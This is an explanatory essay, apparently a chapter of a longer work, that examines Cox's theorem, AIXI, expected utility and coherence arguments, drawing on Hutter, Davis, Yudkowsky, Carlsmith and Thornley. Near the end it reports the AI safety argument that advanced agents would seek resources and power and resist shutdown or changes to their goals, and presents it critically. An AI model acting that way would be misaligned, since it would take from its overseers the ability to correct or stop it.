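The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed an ideal agent, AIXI, around a very broad class of environments: every one that a computer program could simulate. He set out the theory in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) call AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. Hutter teaches Cox's theorem as part of the case for AIXI's use of probability.

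### How AIXI works

At each step AIXI chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know which program runs its environment, so it keeps every program that would have produced exactly what it has seen so far. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each program q gets a weight of 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The idea comes from a general method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It combines Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence with Occam's preference for simple ones.

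AIXI then compares plans, which specify what to do after anything it might observe. It values a plan at

Σ 2^(−|q|) × (total reward that q would give),

summed over the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan. Dividing by the total weight would turn this value into an expected reward without changing the order of the plans.

Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It has one choice left, between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 under either program. The right button gives a reward of 0 under the shorter program and 10 under the longer. The expected rewards are 1 and 2, so AIXI presses the right button.

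If a computable probability distribution generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, the predictions of Solomonoff's method are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities. For a distribution that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected number of predictions that differ from the true probabilities by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000, plus a constant that depends on the programming language.

No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *new intro textbook on aixi* says a good approximation is computable in the limit, meaning a program can get closer and closer without ever showing how close it is. A much cruder approximation has learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker from scratch.

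### What Cox's theorem contributes

Hutter's lecture course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its title with his book, presents Cox's axioms before introducing Solomonoff's weights. It assumes twice-differentiable functions, as Cox's 1946 article does, but adds "some additional denseness conditions" and credits Paris with exposing the loophole they close. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) lists the same axioms without any density condition. The theorem is false in that form, because Halpern's lottery is a counterexample that satisfies all the listed axioms.

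Rathmanner and Hutter use the theorem to argue that every rational agent's beliefs must obey the probability axioms. They find the Dutch book argument more intuitive but less rigorous, because bets don't always reveal beliefs. A bluffing poker player, for example, bets more than her confidence in her hand justifies. They also say that a rational agent must update its beliefs by a unique system, but this is a claim about conditioning that Cox's theorem does not establish.

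With the density condition restored, the theorem could support one part of AIXI, its use of probabilities for beliefs. This part still needs a small repair, because AIXI's probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 add up to less than 1. The sum falls short because some programs print everything seen so far and then stop, or run forever without printing more. Adding "nothing more comes" as a third possibility brings the total to 1, as ordinary probability requires.

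Hutter has to add the prior himself. He tells his students that the axioms determine only the probabilities of certain and impossible events. For everything else he knows of three general principles: indifference, maximum entropy and Occam's razor. He thinks only Occam's razor, combined with Epicurus's principle, works in every situation. In a retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he calls AIXI "complete", whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior open. This is fair, but AIXI is complete because he added a prior to Bayesian statistics.

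The prior also depends on the programming language. In one exercise, Hutter asks students to show that for any string of bits, however complicated, some universal language can describe it with a one-bit program. He then asks them to argue that such a language is unnatural if the string is complex. That seems right, but Cox's theorem has no condition that rules out unnatural languages.

A predictor recovers from a bad choice of language as data arrive, but an agent may not. Suppose AIXI's prior gives half its weight to a world where sitting still earns a reward of 1 a day and any other action ends all reward forever. AIXI will sit still unless it expects acting to earn more than twice as much in the other worlds. While it sits still, it may never see evidence against being in that world.

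Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent gets more reward in one environment without getting less in another. But this is a weak property, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards what it does and penalises a given rival for acting differently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because other agents start with far more knowledge of Earth.

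The rule for choosing actions is another addition. An agent with AIXI's beliefs could judge each button by its worst outcome and press the left one. Rathmanner and Hutter take AIXI's rule from decision theory, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defends it with separate axioms about which bets a rational agent accepts.

### Davis's objections

People who argue for probability in AI usually cite Cox and de Finetti to show that a rational machine's beliefs must be probabilities, and a 1954 theorem of Leonard Savage to show that the machine must also maximise expected utility. This argument does not depend on AIXI. Robert Jacobs and John Kruschke wrote in 2011 that probability theory provides "an optimal calculus" for uncertain information. Davis disputes this use of the theorems, both for AI and for models of the human mind, in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality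 of Probability Theory* (2013).

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doesn't deny that probabilistic models are useful, and he accepts the theorems' premises for the sake of argument. But he thinks "optimal" is the wrong word, because the proofs show that breaking certain conditions is irrational, not that obeying them gives the best results. He thinks the proofs add only very moderate support for probabilistic models and give researchers no reason to avoid other kinds.

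He first argues that the axioms are very weak. Take a conclusion and six pieces of evidence. There are 64 combinations of evidence a person might have, including none, and the axioms allow her any degree of belief in the conclusion for each. This is true as long as every value is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose 1,000 patients can take either of two drugs, both or neither:

| Drugs taken | Patients | Recovered |
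|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 1 |
| Only the first | 80 | 80 |
| Only the second | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 830 | 339 |

The probability of recovery is 0.5 overall, 0.9 for those who took the first drug, 0.9 for those who took the second, and 0.1 for those who took both.

But Davis's 64 numbers leave out how likely the evidence is, and the axioms put more constraints on a reasoner who assigns probabilities to more things. For example, if half the patients took the first drug and 90% of those recovered, the overall recovery rate must be between 45% and 95%.

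### Limited memory and time

That demand is a problem for a machine with limited resources. Davis points out that a general probabilistic model of k propositions needs 2^k − 1 separate numbers, which for 30 propositions is more than a billion. A useful model uses only a small multiple of k numbers, or at most a small multiple of k², usually by assuming that many propositions are independent. The proofs show that some probabilistic model of a coherent reasoner's beliefs exists, but they give no reason to expect a small one.

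A machine also has limited time, so it may have to assign a probability to a claim, such as one about a digit of pi, before it can finish working out what logic requires. If the machine guesses wrongly, Cox's theorem implies only that it has broken one of the theorem's conditions. Logical induction is one proposal for how such a machine should assign probabilities.

Davis illustrates the problem of size with a job interview that includes a ten-question test. The pass mark is five, 90% of those who pass get an offer, and 90% of those who fail don't. Alice predicts an offer for anyone who scores at least five, and is right 90% of the time. Bob builds a probabilistic network in which the chance of an offer can depend on the answers in any way. He needs 1,024 numbers, one for each pattern of right and wrong answers, and about a million past applicants to estimate them. Carol adds hidden variables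 and needs only 84 numbers. Doug takes Alice's rule and adds that it is right with probability 0.9, but Davis thinks this addition is worth essentially nothing.

This slightly understates the usefulness of probability. Bob went wrong by ignoring the total score. A Bayesian who suspected that only the total mattered would need just eleven numbers. Doug's 0.9 would also be useful to an applicant who scored seven and must decide whether to turn down another job. Alice knows the figure too, but if she uses it to advise the applicant, she is reasoning as Doug does. Still, Bob could not have worked out from Cox's theorem that he should look at the total.

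The usual case for probability sometimes includes the claim that a reasoner can assign a probability to any meaningful proposition when needed, and keep all these probabilities consistent. Davis doubts that people have such probabilities. Participants in an experiment will give a number when asked, but it may have little to do with what they thought before the question, and asking differently would produce a different number.

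He is probably right about people, but a defender can say that the theorem concerns how one *ought* to reason. Someone who gets 0.6 by one method and 0.7 by another, and trades on both, is open to a Dutch book. A designer could also build a machine that stores its probabilities. But Cox's conditions describe a reasoner who already has the probabilities, and do not show that a machine could produce one for every proposition. A machine that computes them on demand must make each answer consistent with all its earlier ones, and may run out of time.

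### Priests and babies

Davis also argues that a coherent model can be far worse than an incoherent one. He imagines a psychologist who finds people who don't know that all Roman Catholic priests are men, tells them that there are about 400,000 priests, and shows them photographs of male priests. One model assigns a probability of 0.1 to all priests being men and 0.1 to all being women, and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After three photographs, the probability that all are men is about 33%, and after eleven it is 60%. A second model treats each priest's sex as a separate toss of a fair coin. Seeing one priest gives no information about the others, as with Van Horn's unlinked ravens, so even after eleven photographs the probability that all are men is 1 in 2^399,989.

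The first model seems sensible for priests. But if the photographs are of babies born in Brazil last year, the second, coin-toss model is roughly right and the first is absurd. Under the first model, someone who saw eleven boys would be 60% confident that all five million or so babies were boys. Both models obey the axioms, so Cox's theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Maximum entropy, applied to each person's sex, gives the coin-toss model in both cases. Davis thinks that using the wrong model here would be much more irrational, in the ordinary sense, than committing the conjunction fallacy (judging "A and B" more likely than A), although only the fallacy breaks the axioms.

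A Bayesian can combine the two models and use the evidence to update the weight on each. If the weights start equal, ten photographs of men reduce the coin-toss model's probability to about 0.6%. But ten baby boys would have the same effect, so the starting weights have to be different for babies. Davis objects that such a mixture is invented after the fact, and that the less people know, the more complicated their model has to be.

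His oddest example is a participant who gives 0.1 to "all priests are men" before seeing any photographs, 0.9 after one and after two, and 0.1 after three. These answers still fit the axioms. Suppose he is 98.8% sure that the psychologist will show exactly two photographs if all priests are men, and equally sure that the psychologist will show none if they aren't. In both cases he gives the remaining 1.2% to more than two photographs, and he assumes that any photographs will show men. The first photograph is then strong evidence that all priests are men. A third was equally unlikely in both cases, so his probability returns to 0.1.

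This model has consequences that a psychologist could check, although Davis says it explains nothing beyond what the answers themselves do. If someone updates by conditioning, new evidence can raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 only if he had given that evidence at most a one in nine chance of appearing. The psychologist could have asked him beforehand how likely he was to see a photograph of a male priest. If he had said 50%, he could not be conditioning on that photograph alone.

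### A reply to Davis

A probabilist can reply that nobody dismisses logic for failing to supply premises. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the probability axioms to the axioms of logic, Bayes's rule to the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", and the prior to whatever one assumes about a particular subject. A valid proof from false assumptions can be useless, but mathematicians still want their proofs to be valid. On this view, the coin-toss model of priests shows only that a reasoner needs more than coherence.

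Davis could accept much of this. He grants that if another calculation gives better answers than a probabilistic model, the model presumably has a bug. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that probability is optimal for any machine one might build. Alice's rule will beat Bob's network until Bob has seen very many applicants, and the theorem gives her no reason to switch.

Solomonoff's prior is a better answer to the complaint about mixtures invented after the fact. It fixes the weights before any evidence arrives, and it covers both of Davis's models because a program can compute each of them. It also has a short definition, although it contains infinitely many models. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that a person's probabilities depend on her whole history, so a learner that already knew something about human births and churches could have different expectations for the two sets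 of photographs.

This helps an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. Davis was asking about machines that people can build, which have to approximate the prior. Neither Cox's theorem nor the definition of AIXI determines which approximation to use when a machine has limited memory and time.

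## Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" and the step from belief to choice

Hutter used Cox's theorem to support AIXI's probabilities and took AIXI's rule for choosing actions from decision theory. Yudkowsky argued for probabilities and expected utility together, as "a package deal", in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He wrote the essay for Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, and later posted it on LessWrong.

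Yudkowsky starts by asking why we should expect an advanced AI to reason with probabilities and utilities, when it might use something completely different. An AI would have no reason to care that expected utility is popular with academics and appears in all the textbooks.

Yudkowsky begins with a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The man is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion back to mushroom. He ends up with the mushroom slice he would have had anyway and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

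The argument doesn't show which topping the man should like best. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would have saved him the penny. Yudkowsky thinks a large family of theorems has the same general form: if you avoid self-defeating behaviour of some kind X, we can view you as having some consistency property Y.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he funds the transplant and not the machine, he could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000 by doing the reverse. An administrator whose choices leave no such improvement behaves as if he put a consistent price on a life, with some complications when an option is too big for the budget. Yudkowsky stresses that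 this describes only outward behaviour. If the administrator accepts everything under $500,000 a life and rejects everything over $600,000, and no option falls in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well, and he may never have thought of either.

Yudkowsky argues for the rules of probability in the same way. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will trade an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 is 1.04. They end up with 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands. He defends the product rule with a Dutch book that uses the same three kinds of ticket as the one against the smaller-of-two rule. Cox also derived the product rule, but Yudkowsky's argument for it is that people who break it lose money.

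### "Plus some other assumptions"

Yudkowsky admits that none of these demonstrations is a proper theorem. In his conclusion he names two "professional-grade" theorems, Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem, which concerns choices. His paraphrase of Cox's theorem is roughly that if seeing A and then B leaves you in the same state of belief as seeing B and then A, "plus some other assumptions", then your states of belief correspond to classical probabilities. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* lists Cox's theorem beside the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the complete class theorem and Dutch book arguments, and gives nearly the same paraphrase, with "some other stuff" in place of "some other assumptions".

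The condition about order resembles one of Cox's own assumptions, which *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (Heckerman, 2013) calls consistency. It says that people should believe logically equivalent propositions equally, so "clouds and wind" is as believable as "wind and clouds". The two are also the same information, so rain must be equally plausible given either.

Few people would object to that. Nearly all objections are to the other assumptions: that plausibility is a single number, that the plausibility of a claim determines that of its denial, that a continuous and strictly increasing function gives the plausibility of "A and B", and that the values in use are dense. For example, *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) objects that Cox's result holds only if the function is strictly increasing.

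The condition about order rules out very little without the other conditions, because anyone whose beliefs depend only on her total evidence satisfies it, however strange those beliefs are. The woman at the races rates every open possibility as undecided, so her beliefs depend only on which horses can still win. If she learns that Cedar has lost and then that Birch has lost, she ends up with the same beliefs as if she had heard the news in the opposite order. The reasoner in Halpern's lottery satisfies the condition for the same reason, but no rescaling turns either woman's plausibilities into probabilities.

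An agent can also fail the test even though its beliefs are always probabilities. Suppose that each time a woman looks at a sofa in a dim room, the look sets her confidence that it is green, regardless of her earlier confidence. If one look sets it to 70% and another to 40%, her final confidence depends on which look came last. Yet her beliefs can obey the probability axioms at every moment.

### Learning over time

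She can do this because Yudkowsky's paraphrase is about learning, while Cox's conditions are about how plausible a claim is relative to different bodies of information.

*Belief Update*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov and PeerInfinity, goes further than Yudkowsky's paraphrase. It claims that if your plausibilities meet Cox's axioms at any given time, you must update as Bayes's theorem implies. This conclusion does not follow, because the premise is only about beliefs at one time. The walker, for example, saw clouds but failed to adopt the probability she had assigned to rain given clouds.

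More careful defenders of conditioning treat it as a separate task. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) assumes that degrees of belief are probabilities. It then defines an updating rule, which takes a person's initial beliefs, a list of the evidence she might receive and the item she does receive, and returns new beliefs.

Heckerman noticed that Bayesian theory leaves updating implicit, and wrote separate axioms for it in Cox's style. In his system, an update is a number that measures how much evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. The old belief and the update together determine the new belief, and the updates from two pieces of evidence combine into the update from both. The grouping of three pieces of evidence can't matter, so the combining rule is associative. By the theorem of Aczél's that Cox's proof also uses, the rule is then addition when updates are expressed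 on a suitable scale.

Heckerman shows that if beliefs are probabilities, and the updates from independent pieces of evidence don't affect each other, then an update must be a likelihood ratio, possibly rescaled. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The walker gave a cloudy morning a probability of 0.6 if it was going to rain and about 0.27 if it wasn't, so her ratio is 2.25. Her evening odds on rain were 7 to 3. Multiplying them by 2.25 gives 5.25 to 1, or a probability of 84%, the same figure Bayes's theorem gave before.

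Heckerman's theorem is closer than Cox's to what Yudkowsky describes, because it is about the effect of evidence. But it assumes that the new belief is the old belief in the hypothesis *given* the evidence, so it measures the changes people make by conditioning and doesn't show why they should condition. Heckerman writes that he wasn't trying to prove that updates must take this form.

### A theorem without a penalty

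Arbital defines coherence theorems as showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". It then describes another class of theorems, which show only that beliefs with certain properties can be mapped onto some mathematical structure, and gives the conversion of log odds into probabilities as an example. Cox's theorem belongs to this second class. A philosopher who posts as EJT likewise observes in *There are no coherence theorems* that Cox's theorem makes no reference to dominated strategies.

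Yudkowsky doesn't maintain this distinction in his essay. Shortly after naming Cox's theorem, he writes that if we can't see your behaviour as fitting the structure, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". Cox's theorem implies only that someone whose plausibilities can't be rescaled into probabilities has broken one of its conditions. The woman with separate buying and selling prices broke one without exposing herself to a sure loss.

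### Three people and an umbrella

Even if this gap could be closed, and an ideal agent's beliefs had to be probabilities, we would still not know what the agent would do. Imagine three people with the same beliefs about everything, including a probability of 0.3 for rain. The table shows how good each outcome of a walk is.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
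| Go without | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Suppose three people assign the same plausibilities to everything, including a 30% chance of rain. The first maximises expected utility, so she goes without an umbrella. The second compares options by their worst outcomes, so she takes one. The third only makes forecasts and has no preferences at all. Cox's conditions apply only to plausibilities, so if one of these people satisfies them, all three do.

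We need axioms about preferences to get from the shared beliefs to the maximiser's choice. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses four, none of which is among Cox's conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

The cautious woman has complete and transitive preferences, because she ranks options by a single number, their worst outcome. She violates continuity, which requires that a sufficiently high chance of 10 make up for a small risk of 0. She prefers a sure 6 even if the risk is one in a million. She also violates independence, which requires that mixing the same third possibility into two options not change which one she prefers. She prefers a sure 10 to a sure 6, but if a coin toss might replace either of them with 0, their worst outcomes are equal and she is indifferent.

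Her choice is not a dominated strategy, since she does better than the maximiser if it rains. But over a hundred such days she would collect 600, while the maximiser could expect about 700. The maximiser would fall behind only if it rained on more than 40 of the days, which has a probability of about 1% if the days are independent. That is a good reason to copy the maximiser, at least for someone who faces many small decisions and cares about the total, but a weaker one when a decision is large and comes only once.

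An observer who saw the cautious woman pick up her umbrella could still describe her as maximising expected utility. If she gave rain a probability of p, going without would be worth 10 × (1 − p), which is no more than the umbrella's 6 whenever p is at least 0.4. He might conclude that she puts rain at 40% or more, though she actually puts it at 30%. Under its own assumptions, the complete class theorem guarantees that, for any undominated strategy, some choice of probabilities will fit in this way. He might instead keep the 30% and conclude that she values getting wet at less than about −3.3 rather than 0.

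The probability that the observer infers from the cautious woman's behaviour may not be one she holds, just as the administrator had never thought of the price of a life that the administrator's choices implied. Cox's theorem concerns the probability she believes. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, makes the related point that being able to rationalise someone's behaviour as coherent doesn't make it coherent, because coherence arguments constrain behaviour in combination with the agent's preferences and beliefs. The observer could learn more by asking the woman for her forecast, or by noticing that she takes the umbrella even when rain is very unlikely. An engineer who inferred a cautious machine's forecasts from its actions alone could make the same mistake.

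### The argument for maximising

Yudkowsky offers a separate argument for maximising expected utility. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that a coin toss decides whether the person gets to play. Reversing the preference between the two pairs therefore violates the independence axiom.

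Suppose a woman with these preferences gets to play only if a coin lands tails. A switch, initially set to the sure million, determines which option she gets. Before the toss, she pays a penny to switch to the gamble. The coin lands tails, so she now faces a sure million or a 90% chance of five million, and she pays another penny to switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have given her the same option and saved her two cents. Her probabilities are correct, so Cox's theorem does not apply to her mistake.

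*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, replies that she loses two cents only if she makes a new choice after the toss. She could instead decide on the gamble, pay one penny and leave the switch where it is. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and the post argues that someone who practises it can violate independence without being exploitable. This disagreement is much like the one about Sally's two bets, where Elga saw no reason for Sally to stick to her plan once the first offer had gone. If resolute choice is reasonable, the two-cent loss doesn't show that an ideal agent must maximise expected utility.

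### Many theorems, one structure

Yudkowsky bases his case on many theorems, which he compares to spotlights that all shine on the same mathematical structure. He says that expected utility's academic competitors have far fewer such theorems behind them, and he presents expected utility as an interim answer to the question of how to think about good decisions or an advanced AI. Relying on many theorems is sensible because if people who start from different premises keep arriving at the same rules, the rules are less likely to be a quirk of one proof.

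But the theorems don't all support the same rules. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes one body of work that yields expected utility and another that yields classical probability. In a later discussion, which EJT quotes, Yudkowsky said that probability obeys "its own, simpler coherence constraints". Cox's theorem belongs with the work on probability. It can support the probabilities that go into an expected-utility calculation, but it gives no reason to prefer that calculation to the cautious woman's rule.

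Cox's theorem does add something to the case for probability, because it helps explain why the same laws turn up in such different places. For example, the share of days that are both wet and windy equals the share that are windy times the share of windy days that are wet. Frequencies therefore combine the way Cox requires, and so do betting prices that avoid a sure loss, which makes it less surprising that both follow the laws of probability.

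Counting theorems exaggerates the support, though. Arbital remarks that the family is large partly because relaxing a theorem's assumptions is enough of an improvement to publish. Ten variants of one theorem are not ten independent reasons to believe its conclusion. Different theorems can also share a premise. The usual Dutch book arguments, the accuracy arguments and Cox's theorem all start with a single number for each proposition, so Shafer, who wanted two, could reject them all. If someone is 80% confident that ideal beliefs are single numbers, another theorem that assumes this should not make them more confident of it. Van Horn's 2017 theorem is more useful here because it derives the single number, although Shafer could reject its fourth requirement.

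*On The Independence Axiom* argues from convergence that expected utility's independence axiom is too strong. Several research programmes, such as rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, have relaxed or replaced the axiom since the 1980s. Prospect theory is weak evidence for this conclusion because it was meant to describe how people actually choose, and people make mistakes. Even someone persuaded by the convergence could accept probability while doubting expected utility, because these theories take probabilities as given and change only how choices depend on them.

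Another recent post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (April 2026), questions one of the best-known theorems in the family, Savage's, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. It argues that if the possibilities form an endless list, Savage's axioms conflict with the rule of always preferring an option that dominates another. For example, suppose someone will pick a positive whole number, and each number has a probability of zero. A ticket pays $1 divided by the number. It pays more than a cent only for the first 99 numbers, which together have a probability of zero, and the same reasoning works for any smaller amount. The ticket's expected value is therefore zero, so someone who maximises expected winnings would be indifferent between having it and having nothing, even though it is certain to pay something. The problem arises only with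 infinitely many possibilities, so it doesn't affect the umbrella decision or most other practical ones, but it is awkward for the claim that avoiding dominated strategies and maximising expected utility are the same thing.

Arbital's argument for why an AI would be coherent is that whatever process makes it powerful will tend to remove behaviour that is clearly wasteful and easy to correct. The page allows for exceptions. Perfect coherence takes too much computing power, so an agent might give a mathematical claim a low probability, then give a higher probability to the claim together with a lemma, because the lemma reminded it of a proof. An AI might also keep inconsistencies that do it no harm, since it would gain nothing by correcting them. Some violations of Cox's conditions could therefore survive.

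The cautious woman's rule could survive too, depending on what the process rewards. If designers trained machines to get the highest average score on the walk, the machines would learn to leave the umbrella at home. If the designers discarded any machine that ever scored below 5, the remaining machines would carry umbrellas.

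## Carlsmith's and Thornley's examinations of the coherence theorems

Yudkowsky named Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as the serious mathematics behind his pizza and hospital examples. The philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley later examined these and related theorems to find out what each one proves. Carlsmith is sympathetic to expected utility and wanted to understand the best arguments for it. Thornley thinks AI safety researchers have spent years appealing to theorems that don't exist.

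Carlsmith discusses Cox's theorem in the last of four essays on expected utility, and only as an argument for probabilism. He finds most of its conditions natural. It seems right to him that the plausibility of "A and B" depends on the plausibility of A and of B given A, though he admits he may be biased because he already thinks in probabilities. He is less sure why a degree of belief should be a real number, and leaves that question aside. He hadn't really understood the proof, so he calls the theorem "still a pretty black box".

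He also knew that some published versions have gaps, and his own list of conditions has a gap too. The list requires only that, as their inputs rise, the function for "and" never decreases and the function for "not" never increases. The woman at the races, who rates every open possibility as undecided, meets that requirement, but her plausibilities can't be rescaled into probabilities.

Carlsmith still counts the theorem in favour of probabilism, because it presupposes less than a Dutch book does. A Dutch book argument relies on people's betting prices and uses money as a stand-in for utility. A person who doesn't yet have a utility function may not know what price to name. She could construct one in a common way, with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but that theorem takes her probabilities as given, so her reasoning would be circular. Cox's argument starts from plausibility alone, so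 she can't escape it by refusing to bet, though Carlsmith notes that she can more easily ask why she should care about its conditions.

### Apples and carrots

Unlike Cox's theorem, the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is about choices and involves a penalty. Carlsmith explains it with the example of a farmer who has an empty field and doesn't know whether her farm is normal or weird. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields ten carrots. On a weird farm, planting apples yields five carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. Each apple is worth 1 to her and carrots are worth nothing. The table gives her average harvest in apples.

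| Policy | Normal farm | Weird farm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide | 5 | 2.5 |
| Plant nothing | 0 | 0 |

Planting nothing is the only dominated policy. For each of the other three, any alternative that does better on one farm does worse on the other. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all the possibilities. The coin toss does so when the normal farm has probability 1/3 and the weird one 2/3. Planting apples is then worth 1/3 × 10 and planting carrots 2/3 × 5, both about 3.33, so tossing a coin between them also maximises expected utility.

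A policy that maximises expected utility can't be dominated, because a policy that did better on one farm and at least as well on the other would have a higher expected utility. The proof of the converse uses geometry. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its harvest on the normal farm along one axis and its harvest on the weird farm along the other. The available policies fill a triangle. Any improvement on the coin toss would lie above and to the right of its point, in a region that doesn't overlap the triangle, so a straight line can separate that region from the triangle. On this line, the normal harvest plus twice the weird harvest equals 10. Scaling the weights 1 and 2 to add up to 1 gives the probabilities, 1/3 for the normal farm and 2/3 for the weird farm.

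The proof works only if the farmer can mix policies at random. Suppose a woman can stake $1 on heads or tails, getting $3 back if she is right, or pass. If she can't randomise, passing is undominated, because either bet might lose. But whatever probability she gives to heads, one of the bets has an expected gain of at least $0.50, so passing never maximises expected utility. If she can pick a side by tossing her own coin, she gains $0.50 on average however the original coin lands, so passing is dominated.

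Carlsmith points out that mixing brings in the assumption that a policy should be measured on each farm by its expected utility, since the 5 and 2.5 in the table are averages. The theorem also assumes a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. Its premises therefore already contain much of what someone might hope to derive from avoiding waste alone.

The theorem also doesn't require the farmer to act on her own probabilities. If she is 99% sure that her farm is normal, planting apples has an expected value of 9.9 and planting carrots 0.05. Planting carrots is still undominated, because nothing else does as well on a weird farm. A very cautious farmer might maximize the average harvest she can guarantee by planting apples with a probability of 1/3 and carrots otherwise, for an average of about 3.33 on either farm. An observer could explain her policy by assuming she gives the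 weird farm a probability of 2/3, much as one could misread the woman with the umbrella.

Hardly any policy is dominated if there are enough strange possibilities. Carlsmith imagines a person who considers stabbing a pencil into their own eye. In some possible world, gods give the greatest possible reward to anyone who does this. Every other policy does worse in that world, so none of them dominates the stabbing. He still thinks the theorem gives expected utility some support, because it rules out many policies in small examples like the farm.

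### An argument in three lines

Thornley, who posts as EJT, published *There are no coherence theorems* in February 2023. He was responding to an argument that AI safety researchers had been making for about fifteen years:

1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it can't be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
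3. Therefore, such agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument usually also predict that the agents will seek resources and power and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Thornley uses "coherence theorem" to mean the kind of theorem the argument requires, and claims that none exist.

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". A vulnerability is a weakness that makes a system lose resources without benefit. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked that an agent might have no preference between two options without being indifferent, and also left out the continuity axiom. Omohundro's argument about uncertain outcomes was a simpler version of a 1987 argument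 by Green, who assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence. Green claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for that axiom.

Thornley then checks the theorems that people have cited since.

| Result | Starts from | Conclusion | Involves dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | Plausibilities that meet certain conditions | They can be rescaled into probabilities | No |
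| Dutch book | Prices at which an agent will buy or sell bets | Unless they are probabilities, the agent can lose for sure | Yes |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities, and preferences that meet four axioms | The agent maximises expected utility | No |
| Savage | Preferences that meet another set of axioms | The agent maximises expected utility, for probabilities derived from its preferences | No |
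| Complete class | A utility function over outcomes | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |

Cox's theorem is not a coherence theorem, since it involves neither dominated strategies nor preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve a penalty, but it applies only to an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest to being one, but Thornley objects that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. This assumption is easy to miss in the farm example, because any two harvests can be compared once every harvest has a number.

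Philosophers have tried to justify the axioms about preferences with money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson's book has one for each of the four axioms. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete, so they depend on his argument for completeness.

### The egg and the album

Thornley argues that a person who has to choose between two options may choose arbitrarily without being indifferent between them, so her ability to choose doesn't show that her preferences are complete. If a woman is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, she will prefer one pot once a dollar is added to it. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave her without one. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference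 a preferential gap.

No utility function can describe her preferences. If the egg had a higher or lower utility than the album, she would prefer one to the other. If they had the same utility, she would prefer whichever came with the extra dollar.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher, suggested a money pump for such a case. The woman owns the egg, and someone offers to swap it for the album. She has no preference, so she may accept. The same person then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and $1. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may accept again. She ends up with the egg and a dollar less, though she knew about both offers from the start.

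Carlsmith gives a similar example of someone who refuses to compare the probability of a draw from an urn with that of a claim about the future. She might trade a ticket with a 90% chance of winning ice cream for one that wins if humans reach Mars by 2100, then trade the Mars ticket for one with only a 10% chance of winning.

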